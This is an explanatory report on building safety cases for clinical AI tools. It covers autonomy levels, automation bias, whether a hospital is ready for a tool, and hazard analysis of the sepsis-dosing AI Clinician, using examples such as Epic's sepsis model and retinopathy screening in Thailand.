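In the US, some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of that document, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet this condition because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a program that predicts future heart problems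 from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if the prediction covered the next 24 hours.

When the American Medical Association (AMA) classifies software for billing codes, it also considers whether a clinician can intervene. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026, divides autonomous software into three levels. At level I, a clinician has to accept or reject each recommendation. At level II, the software gives the clinician a "reasonable opportunity" to cancel an action before it happens. At level III, the software starts treatment and continues unless someone intervenes.

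Neither body specifies how much time is needed. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained which decisions are time-critical, so a clinical team has to set its own limit, in minutes, for each function.

The team then records the level in the safety case as context for every claim that depends on it. The record must state where and when the level applies. Festor and colleagues stress that a level is meaningful only for a given task and environment, so the same software can be at level 2 in one hospital and level 3 in another, or change level when the night shift starts.

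### Three examples

The procedure gives these results for a stroke alert, a closed-loop drug pump and an eye-screening system:

| Function | Seen before it takes effect? | Can the clinician check it? | Time to stop it? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke alert: suggests a blocked artery | Yes | Yes, from the scan | Yes | 1 |
| Stroke alert: changes the order of scans | No | Yes, when reading each scan | Only if other scans do not wait too long | 3 |
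| Drug pump during surgery | No | Yes, from the monitors | Yes, the anaesthetist is present | 2 |
| Eye screening: "refer" | Yes | No, but a specialist can | Yes, before any treatment | 3 |
| Eye screening: "rescreen in 12 months" | Yes | No | No, unless someone else examines the eye | 4 |

Stroke software analyses a brain scan and alerts doctors if it detects signs of a blockage in a large artery. FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) explains that the software is only for setting priorities, and that a doctor still has to interpret every scan. Festor and colleagues put such alerts at level 1, while the Macquarie researchers count triage alerts among the autonomous decisions. Both classifications are reasonable, because the alert suggests a diagnosis that the doctor can compare with the scan, but also orders the queue without anyone's approval.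 A patient whose blockage the software misses may therefore wait longer.

A closed-loop pump measures the patient's response to a drug and adjusts the dose to reach a target. Researchers have built prototypes that control sedation or blood pressure during surgery. Festor and colleagues put them at level 2 because the anaesthetist sets the target, watches throughout and can take over. The same pump would be at least level 3 if a hospital used it overnight on a ward where one nurse looked after several patients, and level 4 if nobody could respond to an alarm in time. The AI Clinician would need still more scrutiny in this role because it chooses doses without a target set by a clinician.

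IDx-DR screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. If the retinal photographs are good enough, it reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should return in 12 months (Retinal Physician, *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*). A general practitioner can refer the patient without interpreting the photographs, according to Macquarie University's *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making*.

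The practitioner has plenty of time to check the result before the patient leaves, but usually lacks the skill. A specialist will discover a false alarm, but after a false negative, perhaps nobody will examine the eye for a year. This puts that result at level 4 even though a doctor delivers it. The manufacturer keeps the operating scope narrow. The FDA's terms, which Innolitics reproduces, limit the device to one camera model and to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

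### Advice that nobody has time to check

The most common mistake in assigning a level is probably to copy it from the tool's label. The manufacturer describes the tool as advisory and the hospital records level 1, but clinicians on the ward don't have time to question the advice. The tool then makes the decisions, and the safety case relies on a check that nobody performs.

Suppose one doctor covers 16 patients at night, and the sepsis tool issues a new recommendation for each patient every four hours. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking will take 40 minutes of every hour. If the hospital switches to hourly recommendations, checking will require 160 minutes every hour, so the doctor will end up accepting many recommendations without properly checking them.

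Clinicians can use a tool in ways its label does not cover, as stroke alerts show. In its 2022 letter, the FDA warned that some healthcare providers might not know that the software is meant only to set priorities. It cannot rule out a blockage, and some versions do not cover every artery in the brain. A team that stands down because no alert has arrived is using the software to make a diagnosis, and may miss a stroke. Vivek Bansal, a physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, thinks any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient under time pressure. The FDA letter gives no figures on how often teams use the software for diagnosis.

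Urgency leaves less time to check the tool's advice and, according to the FDA's 2026 guidance, increases automation bias. A doctor may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because the tool gave no advice.

Manufacturers have reasons to keep the advisory label. It can help keep software outside device regulation in the United States, and everywhere it leaves responsibility with the clinician. Hospitals may like it too, because a level 1 tool seems to need less evidence. Festor and colleagues write that the requirements at level 1 are "quite low", since a fault should have little effect on decisions, but that is true only while clinicians actually decide for themselves.

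The hospital should therefore classify the tool by how staff use it, or will use it, on the busiest shift. Before deployment, someone can time the checks and count how many each clinician would face. After deployment, the hospital can use the tool's logs to measure how long each recommendation was on the screen before a doctor accepted it. If doctors accept recommendations within two seconds, hour after hour, that is strong evidence that nobody is checking them. A slower response does not prove that the doctor would have caught an error, so the hospital needs to test that separately.

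If clinicians are not really checking the tool's recommendations, the hospital can make a real check possible, for instance by issuing fewer recommendations or adding staff. Otherwise it must classify the tool at the higher level and meet that level's requirements. At level 3, the tool must be able to detect when its output is uncertain, a function that the developers of an advisory product may not have built. Keeping a doctor in place only to take the blame does not help the patient. If clinicians cannot understand, predict and control a system that is less reliable than a person, Bienefeld and colleagues advise either leaving the task to people or no longer holding the clinicians accountable for the result.

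### What a single number leaves out

Many researchers object that one number cannot describe a clinical system's autonomy. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, argues that a single label can hide important differences and proposes reporting four things: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who sets the goals and remains accountable. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* criticises simply dividing software into assisting and autonomous, and proposes grading autonomy by who monitors and responds to medical events, whether a backup exists, and the context of use.

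The objection is right that risk does not always rise with autonomy. A level 3 system that reorders routine scans may endanger nobody, while a level 1 tool that recommends noradrenaline can contribute to a death. Festor and colleagues make the same point by comparing a machine that mows a lawn badly with a car that leaves its lane on a motorway. Shujaat accepts the point too, because risk depends on how invasive and reversible the procedure is and how vulnerable the patient is.

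Even a clear scale can be hard to apply. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that after more than four years of applications under the AMA's classification, applicants and reviewers still needed more clarity about the boundaries between categories.

In a safety case, the team uses the level of autonomy to choose which evidence to gather, and measures risk separately. At level 1, evidence about doctors' judgement matters most. At level 2, the team has to show that the person watching notices trouble and takes over. Evidence about the tool's calls for help matters most at level 3, and at level 4 the team has to show that the tool is safe throughout its operating scope without any help. The amount of evidence needed then depends on how severe a failure would be, as in aviation.

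*Defining autonomy in medical AI* proposes levels of autonomy based on risk, to guide regulation and clinical evaluation. Combining the two might suit a regulator who has to sort thousands of products. It is less useful to a team writing one safety case, because a high combined score could mean either that nobody is supervising the tool or that the drug is dangerous, and these problems need different safeguards.

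The reply works only if readers do not mistake the autonomy level for a risk rating. A busy hospital board may well read "level 1" as "low risk", so the safety case should never give the level alone. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery, sensibly lists what to declare for each automated function, including its operating domain, handover plan, failure modes, override rights and accountable supervisor.

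For the sepsis tool, the entry for noradrenaline might read: "The tool may operate at level 1 on the Festor scale from 8 am to 8 pm, in a unit where one doctor covers no more than eight patients and checks every dose before a nurse changes the pump. Untreated low blood pressure can kill within hours. The consultant on duty is accountable for each dose. Outside these hours the unit switches the tool off." Fluid would need its own entry, because a doctor cannot simply reverse a mistake noticed after the fluid has gone in.

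## Judging whether a hospital or clinic is ready

A hospital is ready for a tool when it meets the conditions that the safety case assumes and that only the hospital can meet. For example, the case for the sepsis tool may assume that one doctor covers no more than eight patients, but only the hospital can provide enough doctors. In GSN, this condition appears as an assumption in the manufacturer's argument. The hospital has to turn it into a claim and support it with evidence, such as staff rotas.

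Readiness applies to a particular tool, level of autonomy and group of patients. A unit may be ready to take advice on noradrenaline during the day but not at night, so a reviewer would learn very little from a general certificate of "AI readiness".

### The same tool in different places

The most worrying evidence that the site matters comes from a randomised trial of an alert that used no machine learning. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up that used a simple rule about blood creatinine to warn doctors when a patient's kidney function had suddenly fallen. The trial included 6,030 patients at six hospitals in one US health system, all using the same alert and protocol. Overall, the alert made no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it got worse, needed dialysis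 or died.

Deaths differed by type of hospital. At the four teaching hospitals, 7.9% of patients with the alert died within 14 days, compared with 9.0% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with the alert died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without it (8.6%).

The second gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The death rate at those two hospitals had also been 8.6% two years before the trial, so the comparison group's rate was not unusually low. Before the alerts began at either site, the researchers had also planned to compare hospitals, although they split them into teaching and non-teaching only afterwards. They found that extra fluid, the number of other alerts and the type of staff who received the warning did not explain the deaths. The alert may have distracted staff from more important work, or the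 larger hospitals may have had safeguards that the smaller ones lacked, for example against wrong drug doses. Wilson and colleagues rightly treat the result as a hypothesis, because two hospitals can differ from four others in many ways.

The trial's safety board could easily have missed the problem, because its interim analyses combined all six hospitals. Pooled results still provide little information about individual sites. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, reviewed 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury but not with fewer deaths.

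A learned model's accuracy can also vary between sites. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model developed by Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical records software. In 2021, researchers published a test of it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is how often the model gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model issued alerts for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of its alerts were right.

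Much of the gap came from definitions. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A hospital therefore has to check what a manufacturer's figure measures as well as whether it holds locally. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 47% to 83% across several outside tests.

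Epic released a second version in 2022, and hospitals can now tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. It did better than the first version everywhere, but the sites still differed widely:

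| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning time | Sepsis cases with no reliable early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours | 20% |

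If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The last column depends largely on how fast a hospital can run a blood test. Epic advises users to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour without one. The model also did worse at the two specialist centres, where patients were more complex, so it may not work well even in a well-staffed hospital. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Its accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because an alert can prompt the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

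For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were trying Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the software was more than 90% accurate and could return a result within ten minutes, where patients had been waiting up to ten weeks for a specialist's reading. The developers had designed it to reject poor photographs in order to protect that accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse described screening only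 ten patients in two hours.

The software worked as designed, but the clinics lacked the lighting and connections its designers had assumed. The immediate result was delay and extra travel for patients, and a patient who cannot make the second trip goes unscreened. A later trial in the national programme, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found the software about as accurate as retina specialists. It still rejected between 8% and 39% of images, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Google (2025) has since announced a partnership to support about a million screenings over ten years in Thai communities with few resources.

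### What the site has to show

**Data and equipment.** The hospital's data feeds and equipment have to resemble those the manufacturer used to test the model. The best evidence comes from running the tool on current patients without showing anyone its output. Staff can then check the tool's inputs against the bedside monitor and the patient's chart, and record how late they arrive and how often they are missing. In an eye clinic, a morning's photographs taken by the usual nurse in the usual room would be enough to reveal a lighting problem.

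**Staff.** Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that sets four conditions for real oversight: clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Training records that include test results can support the first. To show that staff have enough time, the hospital should use the rotas they actually worked, including nights when someone was ill. Authority is harder to demonstrate. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) warns that oversight suffers where people do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI. A manager's assurance that anyone may overrule the tool is weak evidence. An anonymous survey of junior doctors and nurses would be better, along with examples of cases where they overruled it.

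**Response time.** The team adds up the longest gap between readings and the times it takes a nurse to notice a problem, a doctor to arrive, and staff to change the treatment. The total has to be shorter than the time the hazard takes to harm the patient. Average times are unsuitable because patients come to harm when the response is slower than usual. The hospital can measure the delays with unannounced drills.

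**Fallback.** Staff need a way to treat patients when the tool is off, and they need to keep practising that method. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2025), in *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, quote a head nurse on what happens when technology fails: "you need to solve it quickly on your own". Switching the tool off during a busy shift, as a drill, will show whether staff can still manage without it. The fallback also needs enough capacity. The Thai clinics' fallback was a specialist elsewhere, but many patients would have struggled to get there.

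**Local monitoring.** Someone at the site has to track the tool's results there, with limits agreed in advance for when to investigate or stop. Small hospitals treat so few patients that harm is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a unit treats 50 patients a year and a tool raises their death rate from 8.6% to 15.6%, as the kidney alert may have done. The unit would see about eight deaths instead of four. But even if the tool did no harm, the unit would see eight or more deaths about one year in 16. It should therefore pool its results with similar hospitals and also track more frequent events, such as periods of low blood pressure.

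One named person has to be responsible for clinical safety and able to switch the tool off. NHS England's guidance on AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded conversations, asks adopters to assign a clinical safety officer, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). A name on a form is little evidence that the officer can do the job, so a reviewer should ask how many hours a week the officer has for the work, who covers holidays, and whether the officer has ever stopped a system.

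### Dividing the work with the manufacturer

AMLAS is mainly a method for manufacturers. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) appraised it for use in healthcare. The University of York reports that the project's partners found it close to actual practice but thought it needed a healthcare supplement. NHS Digital, now part of NHS England, published one.

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* involves clinicians from the first stage, where they help to describe the clinical pathway, and again when developers check the training data. The hospital's main role comes at the sixth stage, deployment. By then the hospital and the manufacturer should have agreed who integrates the tool, how they will monitor it, what happens if it fails and who manages changes to the model. The manufacturer also has to state the intended use and its limits at the outset,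 so that nobody gradually extends the tool to other purposes. If a manufacturer says it can integrate and monitor the tool without the hospital's help, NHS Digital advises asking for clear evidence.

NHS Digital leaves the exact division to the two parties. Shakir Laher, who worked on the appraisal, has proposed four argument modules for the organisations that adopt a tool: transparency, technical integration, human factors and clinical pathway. For the sepsis tool, the two sides might fill them in like this:

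| Module | What the manufacturer supplies | What the hospital has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Sources of training data, test results and known limits | Doctors know those limits, including what the tool cannot see |
| Technical integration | Required inputs, units and maximum delays | Readings arrive in time and match the bedside monitor |
| Human factors | A screen that it has tested with doctors | Doctors on this unit have time to check a dose and feel free to reject it |
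| Clinical pathway | Which patients the tool is for, and at what point in treatment | A doctor reviews the dose at that point, and staff can carry on if the tool stops |

Problems are most likely when the hospital and the manufacturer each assume that the other is watching for changes. The hospital may replace a laboratory analyser without telling the manufacturer, or the manufacturer may update the model without telling the ward. The contract should require each to warn the other before making such a change.

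A manufacturer can also protect itself by setting conditions that hardly any ward could meet, such as requiring a specialist to review every output within a minute. If the hospital signs, it takes the blame for failures that both sides could have predicted. It should send the safety case back and ask for evidence that covers its actual staffing.

### Two invented hospitals and the sepsis tool

Northgate is a city teaching hospital with 14 intensive-care beds. It is staffed like the six units Bienefeld and colleagues observed, where each resident doctor oversaw up to five patients. Fell Valley is a small-town hospital with six beds. Both want the sepsis tool at level 1. In this example, the safety case requires staff to correct low blood pressure within 20 minutes.

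| Condition | Northgate | Fell Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Data and equipment | Continuous pressure readings, but no record of fluid given in the operating theatre | Cuff readings every 15 minutes, with complete fluid records |
| Staff | One doctor for five patients at all hours | One doctor for six patients, who also covers another ward at night |
| Longest delay before treatment | 11 minutes | 25 minutes by day, 37 at night |
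| Fallback | Written dosing protocol, with a successful drill last month | The same protocol, which staff use every day |
| Local monitoring | 600 sepsis patients a year and a weekly review | 50 sepsis patients a year and no review |
| Named person | A safety officer with two days a week for the work | A consultant with the title but no time for the work |

Northgate's delay consists of one minute between readings, two for a nurse to notice, three for the doctor to arrive and five to change the infusion. Fell Valley's delay by day differs only in that its readings are 15 minutes apart. At night, its doctor may need 15 minutes to arrive.

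Northgate looks ready except for a dangerous gap in the tool's data. When a patient arrives from surgery, the tool has no record of the litres of fluid the anaesthetist gave, so it may recommend more fluid and could also get the noradrenaline dose wrong. Northgate should exclude surgical patients until it connects the theatre records to the tool, but can use it for other patients at any hour.

Fell Valley can fix its daytime problem with arterial lines, which measure pressure continuously through a thin tube in an artery. If every patient treated with the tool has one, the longest delay falls to 11 minutes by day and 23 at night. The hospital could then use the tool during the day, provided it also gives the consultant time for the work and finds similar hospitals to pool results with. At night the delay would still exceed the limit, so the hospital should switch the tool off or bring in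 a second doctor.

Neither hospital is ready for level 2, because neither has a clinician who can watch each patient's dosing continuously. An overall score would hide this, because Northgate would probably score much higher than the other hospital despite its missing fluid records.

### Places with few clinicians

Both invented hospitals have an intensive-care doctor, but many real hospitals do not. If a hospital must have enough clinicians to supervise a tool before using it, the places with the greatest need may never qualify. According to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?*, clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries care for extraordinarily large numbers of patients with little time or diagnostic equipment.

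Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that doctors are poorly prepared for the supervision that policymakers expect of them. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs (BMJ Future Health, 2026). Many small hospitals also lack the staff to test tools locally, so the whole burden of checking them falls on the clinician at the bedside. Price's alternative, described in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, is for hospitals to give clinicians narrower and clearer duties for now. In the longer run, regulators would have developers test whether tools can work with minimal oversight where there is little medical expertise, and experts would check random samples of the results.

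The argument is strongest where patients would otherwise not be examined at all. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, or one for every 22,500. Requiring a specialist to confirm every result on the spot would leave most of those people unscreened. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* similarly argues that governments took managed risks when they expanded the role of community health workers, who now number more than six million and have extended essential care to billions of people.

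Price's proposal would remove the need for constant supervision but few of the other conditions. If no clinician checks the output, the tool is at level 3 or 4, and the safety case needs much stronger evidence about the tool itself. The clinic still needs a working camera, decent light and somewhere to send patients who need treatment. In *Distributed Governance of Medical AI*, Price (2022) also expects AI to behave differently in poorly resourced clinics than in the well-resourced hospitals where developers build it, which is a reason to test it in those clinics. The Thai field study did this, and the problems it found, such as bad lighting, are far cheaper to fix than a shortage of specialists.

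A claim that the alternative is no care also needs evidence. The non-teaching hospitals in the kidney trial were already treating their patients, and the extra advice may have made things worse. A hospital with no intensive-care doctor may still have nurses who follow a simple protocol for sepsis, and the tool would have to do better than that protocol.

The objection still has some force because testing costs money. If every site has to repeat every test, the poorest sites will get useful tools last, and patients will be harmed while they wait. Manufacturers and health ministries could instead test a tool thoroughly at a sample of small sites and give the rest a short list of things to check. Some unsuitable clinics would pass, and Price's spot checks might take months to find them. That risk seems worth taking for eye screening, where the disease usually progresses slowly and the alternative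 is often no examination. It is not worth taking for a tool that controls noradrenaline with nobody nearby to notice falling blood pressure, because the patient could die long before the first spot check.

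## Turning clinical hazards into safety requirements

Northgate and Fell Valley, the two invented hospitals, had to correct low blood pressure within 20 minutes. That limit is a safety requirement, a testable condition that the model, the user or the setting must meet to control a hazard. A team has to find the hazards before it can write such requirements. NHS Digital's guidance, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, puts this work before the first of the six AMLAS stages because every later stage depends on it. If the team misses a hazard, it will probably not check the training data for it, test for it or monitor it.

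### Mapping the pathway and applying guide words

The team first draws the clinical pathway, showing each step, who carries it out and what information passes to the next. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) does this for a reinforcement-learning model that, like the AI Clinician, recommends fluid and vasopressor doses. In its pathway, a doctor proposes doses, sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse then gives the drugs. Most advisory tools show their recommendation first, but Jia and colleagues reversed the order so that later trials could measure how much the model changes doctors' minds.

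The team then goes through the steps with a short list of guide words, which are prompts for ways a step could go wrong. The practice comes from the chemical industry, where engineers apply the words to flows through pipes. Jia and colleagues used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a version for flows of information. It gave them six hazards for the vasopressor:

| Guide word | Hazard |
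|---|---|
| Omission | The patient gets no vasopressor |
| Commission | The patient gets a vasopressor without needing one |
| Incorrect | The patient gets the wrong vasopressor |
| Incorrect | The patient gets the wrong dose |
| Incorrect | The dose changes suddenly |
| Late | The vasopressor arrives late |

They left out "early" because researchers are still studying whether patients should get vasopressors sooner. That seems a mistake, because an open clinical question is a reason to record a possible hazard and mark it as uncertain. "Early" also covers sequence errors, such as a nurse changing the pump before the doctor has reviewed the dose. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. Many of the hazards it identified came from premature actions, poor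 timing or people misreading what the robot was doing, without any component failing.

For each hazard, the analysts work backwards through the pathway to find causes. Jia and colleagues listed 19 causes of a sudden change in vasopressor dose, including a kinked line, a nurse's calculation error, test results from the wrong patient, and a doctor accepting a bad recommendation. Only five of the 19 concerned the design or training of the model, so a team that examined only the software would have missed most of them.

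Clinicians have to take part in this work. NHS Digital warns that engineers and safety specialists are unlikely to identify the hazards correctly on their own, and that different steps may need different clinicians. Jia and colleagues' team had two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant. It had no nurse, although six of the 19 causes arise when a nurse gives the drug.

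### Analysing who controls what

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a failure of control instead of a chain of broken parts. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning, sets out five steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, which hazards could lead to them and where the system's boundary lies.
2. Draw who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller receives.
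3. Find the control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each might happen.
5. Write requirements that prevent them.

In the third step, analysts ask what would happen if a controller failed to act, acted wrongly, acted at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or too late. For example, a doctor might raise the noradrenaline dose while the screen still shows a blood pressure reading from ten minutes ago. The doctor may then raise the dose again, and the patient's pressure may climb too high, even though the pump, the sensor and the model are all working. Including feedback in the diagram makes this hazard easier to spot.

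A learned policy complicates the fourth step because it has no written rules to inspect. The analysts have to look for reasons in the training data, the reward and the inputs.

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to software that helps clinicians distinguish healthy from diseased cases. They treated the clinician and the software as two controllers and identified five hazards:

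- the clinician relies too heavily on the software
- the clinician rejects its advice out of distrust
- the software gives unclear or inconsistent explanations
- communication between the two breaks down
- the clinician's understanding does not match the software's output

They derived 12 unsafe control actions from these, and 22 scenarios that could cause them. In one scenario, the software gives a technically correct explanation that does not fit how the clinician thinks about the case, so the clinician misreads it. An analyst who applied guide words only to the software's output could miss this, since the output is correct. But the methods differ only in degree, because Jia and colleagues also identified automation bias using guide words.

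Hagiwara and colleagues deliberately excluded faults in the algorithm and the data, so their analysis could only be part of a safety case. Some of their constraints are impossible to test as written, such as the requirement that clinicians not rely too heavily on the software. A hospital could test a narrower version, for example that doctors reject at least nine in ten dangerous recommendations that testers plant among ordinary ones.

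One of their remedies could create a new hazard. Their prototype screen warns the clinician when different methods of explaining the software's diagnosis disagree. The researchers treated an agreement score of 0.4 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, as low. On 40 images of skin lesions, two methods that highlight the influential parts of an image scored only 0.13 on average, although agreement varied substantially between images. At that threshold, the warning would still appear on most images, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. The researchers have not yet tested the screen with clinicians.

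No single method finds every hazard. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In a two-hour session, five staff answered "what if" questions about each step and identified 61 risks. In a six-hour session, five other staff with matching jobs rated how each step could fail and identified 72. Fewer than half the risks on either list appeared on the other, and neither list overlapped much with the results of earlier incident investigations and staff interviews. Different people attended each session, which may explain some of the difference between the lists.

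A clinical team should therefore use at least two hazard analysis methods and compare the results with its incident reports. Stefanakos and colleagues used guide words to find technical and procedural faults, and STPA to find unsafe interactions between people and the robot. The same combination would suit the sepsis tool.

### From a sudden change in dose to a safer model

Jia and colleagues redesigned a model to address one of their six hazards, a sudden change in vasopressor dose. Because noradrenaline wears off quickly, a sharp cut in dose can make blood pressure collapse. A sharp increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm.

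The researchers' main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be "close to clinician practice". Five supporting requirements covered the model's inputs, its reward, the cost function that guides training, its settings and the choice of patients. They built a first model to meet the supporting requirements, then checked the largest change between consecutive doses for each of 2,160 test patients. They counted a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute as hazardous.

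| Who or what chose the doses | Patients with a hazardous change |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| First model | 756 (35%) |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) |

The first model badly failed the main requirement even though its developers had addressed all five supporting requirements. A safety case therefore cannot treat good design practice as evidence that a hazard is controlled.

The researchers made two changes. The first model looked only at the patient's current state, so they added an input showing how the dose had changed. They also added a penalty to the cost function:

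penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows with the excess above that. The developers choose λ, which sets how strongly the penalty influences training. Together, the changes removed more than three-quarters of the hazardous cases.

Jia and colleagues concluded that the modified model met the main requirement. That conclusion is generous, because the model's rate was still nearly three times the clinicians' rate and the requirement does not specify how close the two must be. The threshold is also questionable. The model chooses among five dose bands, and the researchers represented each band by its median. A jump from zero to the top band is 0.786 and counts as hazardous, but a jump from the lowest non-zero band to the top is 0.746 and does not. Clinicians would be unlikely to see much difference between the two. A better requirement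 would set a maximum rate and base its threshold on the effect on patients rather than on the model's dose bands.

Requirements can also conflict. A limit on sudden changes protects a stable patient but could delay treatment for one whose blood pressure has just collapsed. The team has to state which requirement takes priority and test the model on patients to whom both apply.

### Four dangerous choices

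The AI Clinician had a more basic weakness, the lack of fixed rules to prevent obviously dangerous decisions. Yan Jia noticed this while applying AMLAS, according to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022). For the 2022 study, clinicians in the team defined four such decisions, which were to give too little or too much of each drug. The table uses mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries, and central venous pressure (CVP), a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation, both in millimetres of mercury.

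| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | Times the condition occurred | Unsafe choices by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or less and CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
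| D | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Festor and colleagues compared the model's recommendations with clinicians' recorded choices at 984,269 decision points. They then retrained the model, deducting 30 points from its reward wherever the records showed one of the four unsafe choices. They set this penalty by trial and error.

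| Who or what chose | Unsafe choices | Share of all decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The clinicians' figures for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may have met two definitions, or one of the figures may be wrong.

The original model made fewer unsafe choices than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, and the difference in C could have been due to chance. Retraining brought the total to 12% below the clinicians' total, partly because the new model recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. But the percentages are small mainly because most decision points involved patients in none of the four conditions. Those conditions occurred at most 158,028 times, so even the retrained model made an unsafe choice in about one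 case in eight. The penalty discourages these choices but doesn't rule them out, whereas a fixed rule outside the model could block them all.

Festor and colleagues also estimated each policy's value, meaning the total reward expected from following it. The value was 99.5 for the original model, 90 for the retrained one and about 0 for clinicians, and they concluded that retraining had not seriously harmed performance. These figures cannot show whether it did, because the penalties lower the value even if patients do equally well, and estimates made from records of other people's decisions are weak evidence.

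The records also don't show why clinicians acted as they did. In scenario A they left low pressure untreated more often in patients who were less ill, probably because they judged some of these patients could tolerate it. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that a patient with a brain haemorrhage may need unusually high pressure. Some "unsafe" choices were therefore correct, so the comparison is biased against clinicians and the retraining penalised some good decisions.

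Experts chose the scenarios. There is no agreed threshold for low or high blood pressure, but the researchers repeated the comparison across a range of thresholds, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them. They did not cover other known dangers, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure, or examine whether patients fared worse after an unsafe choice.

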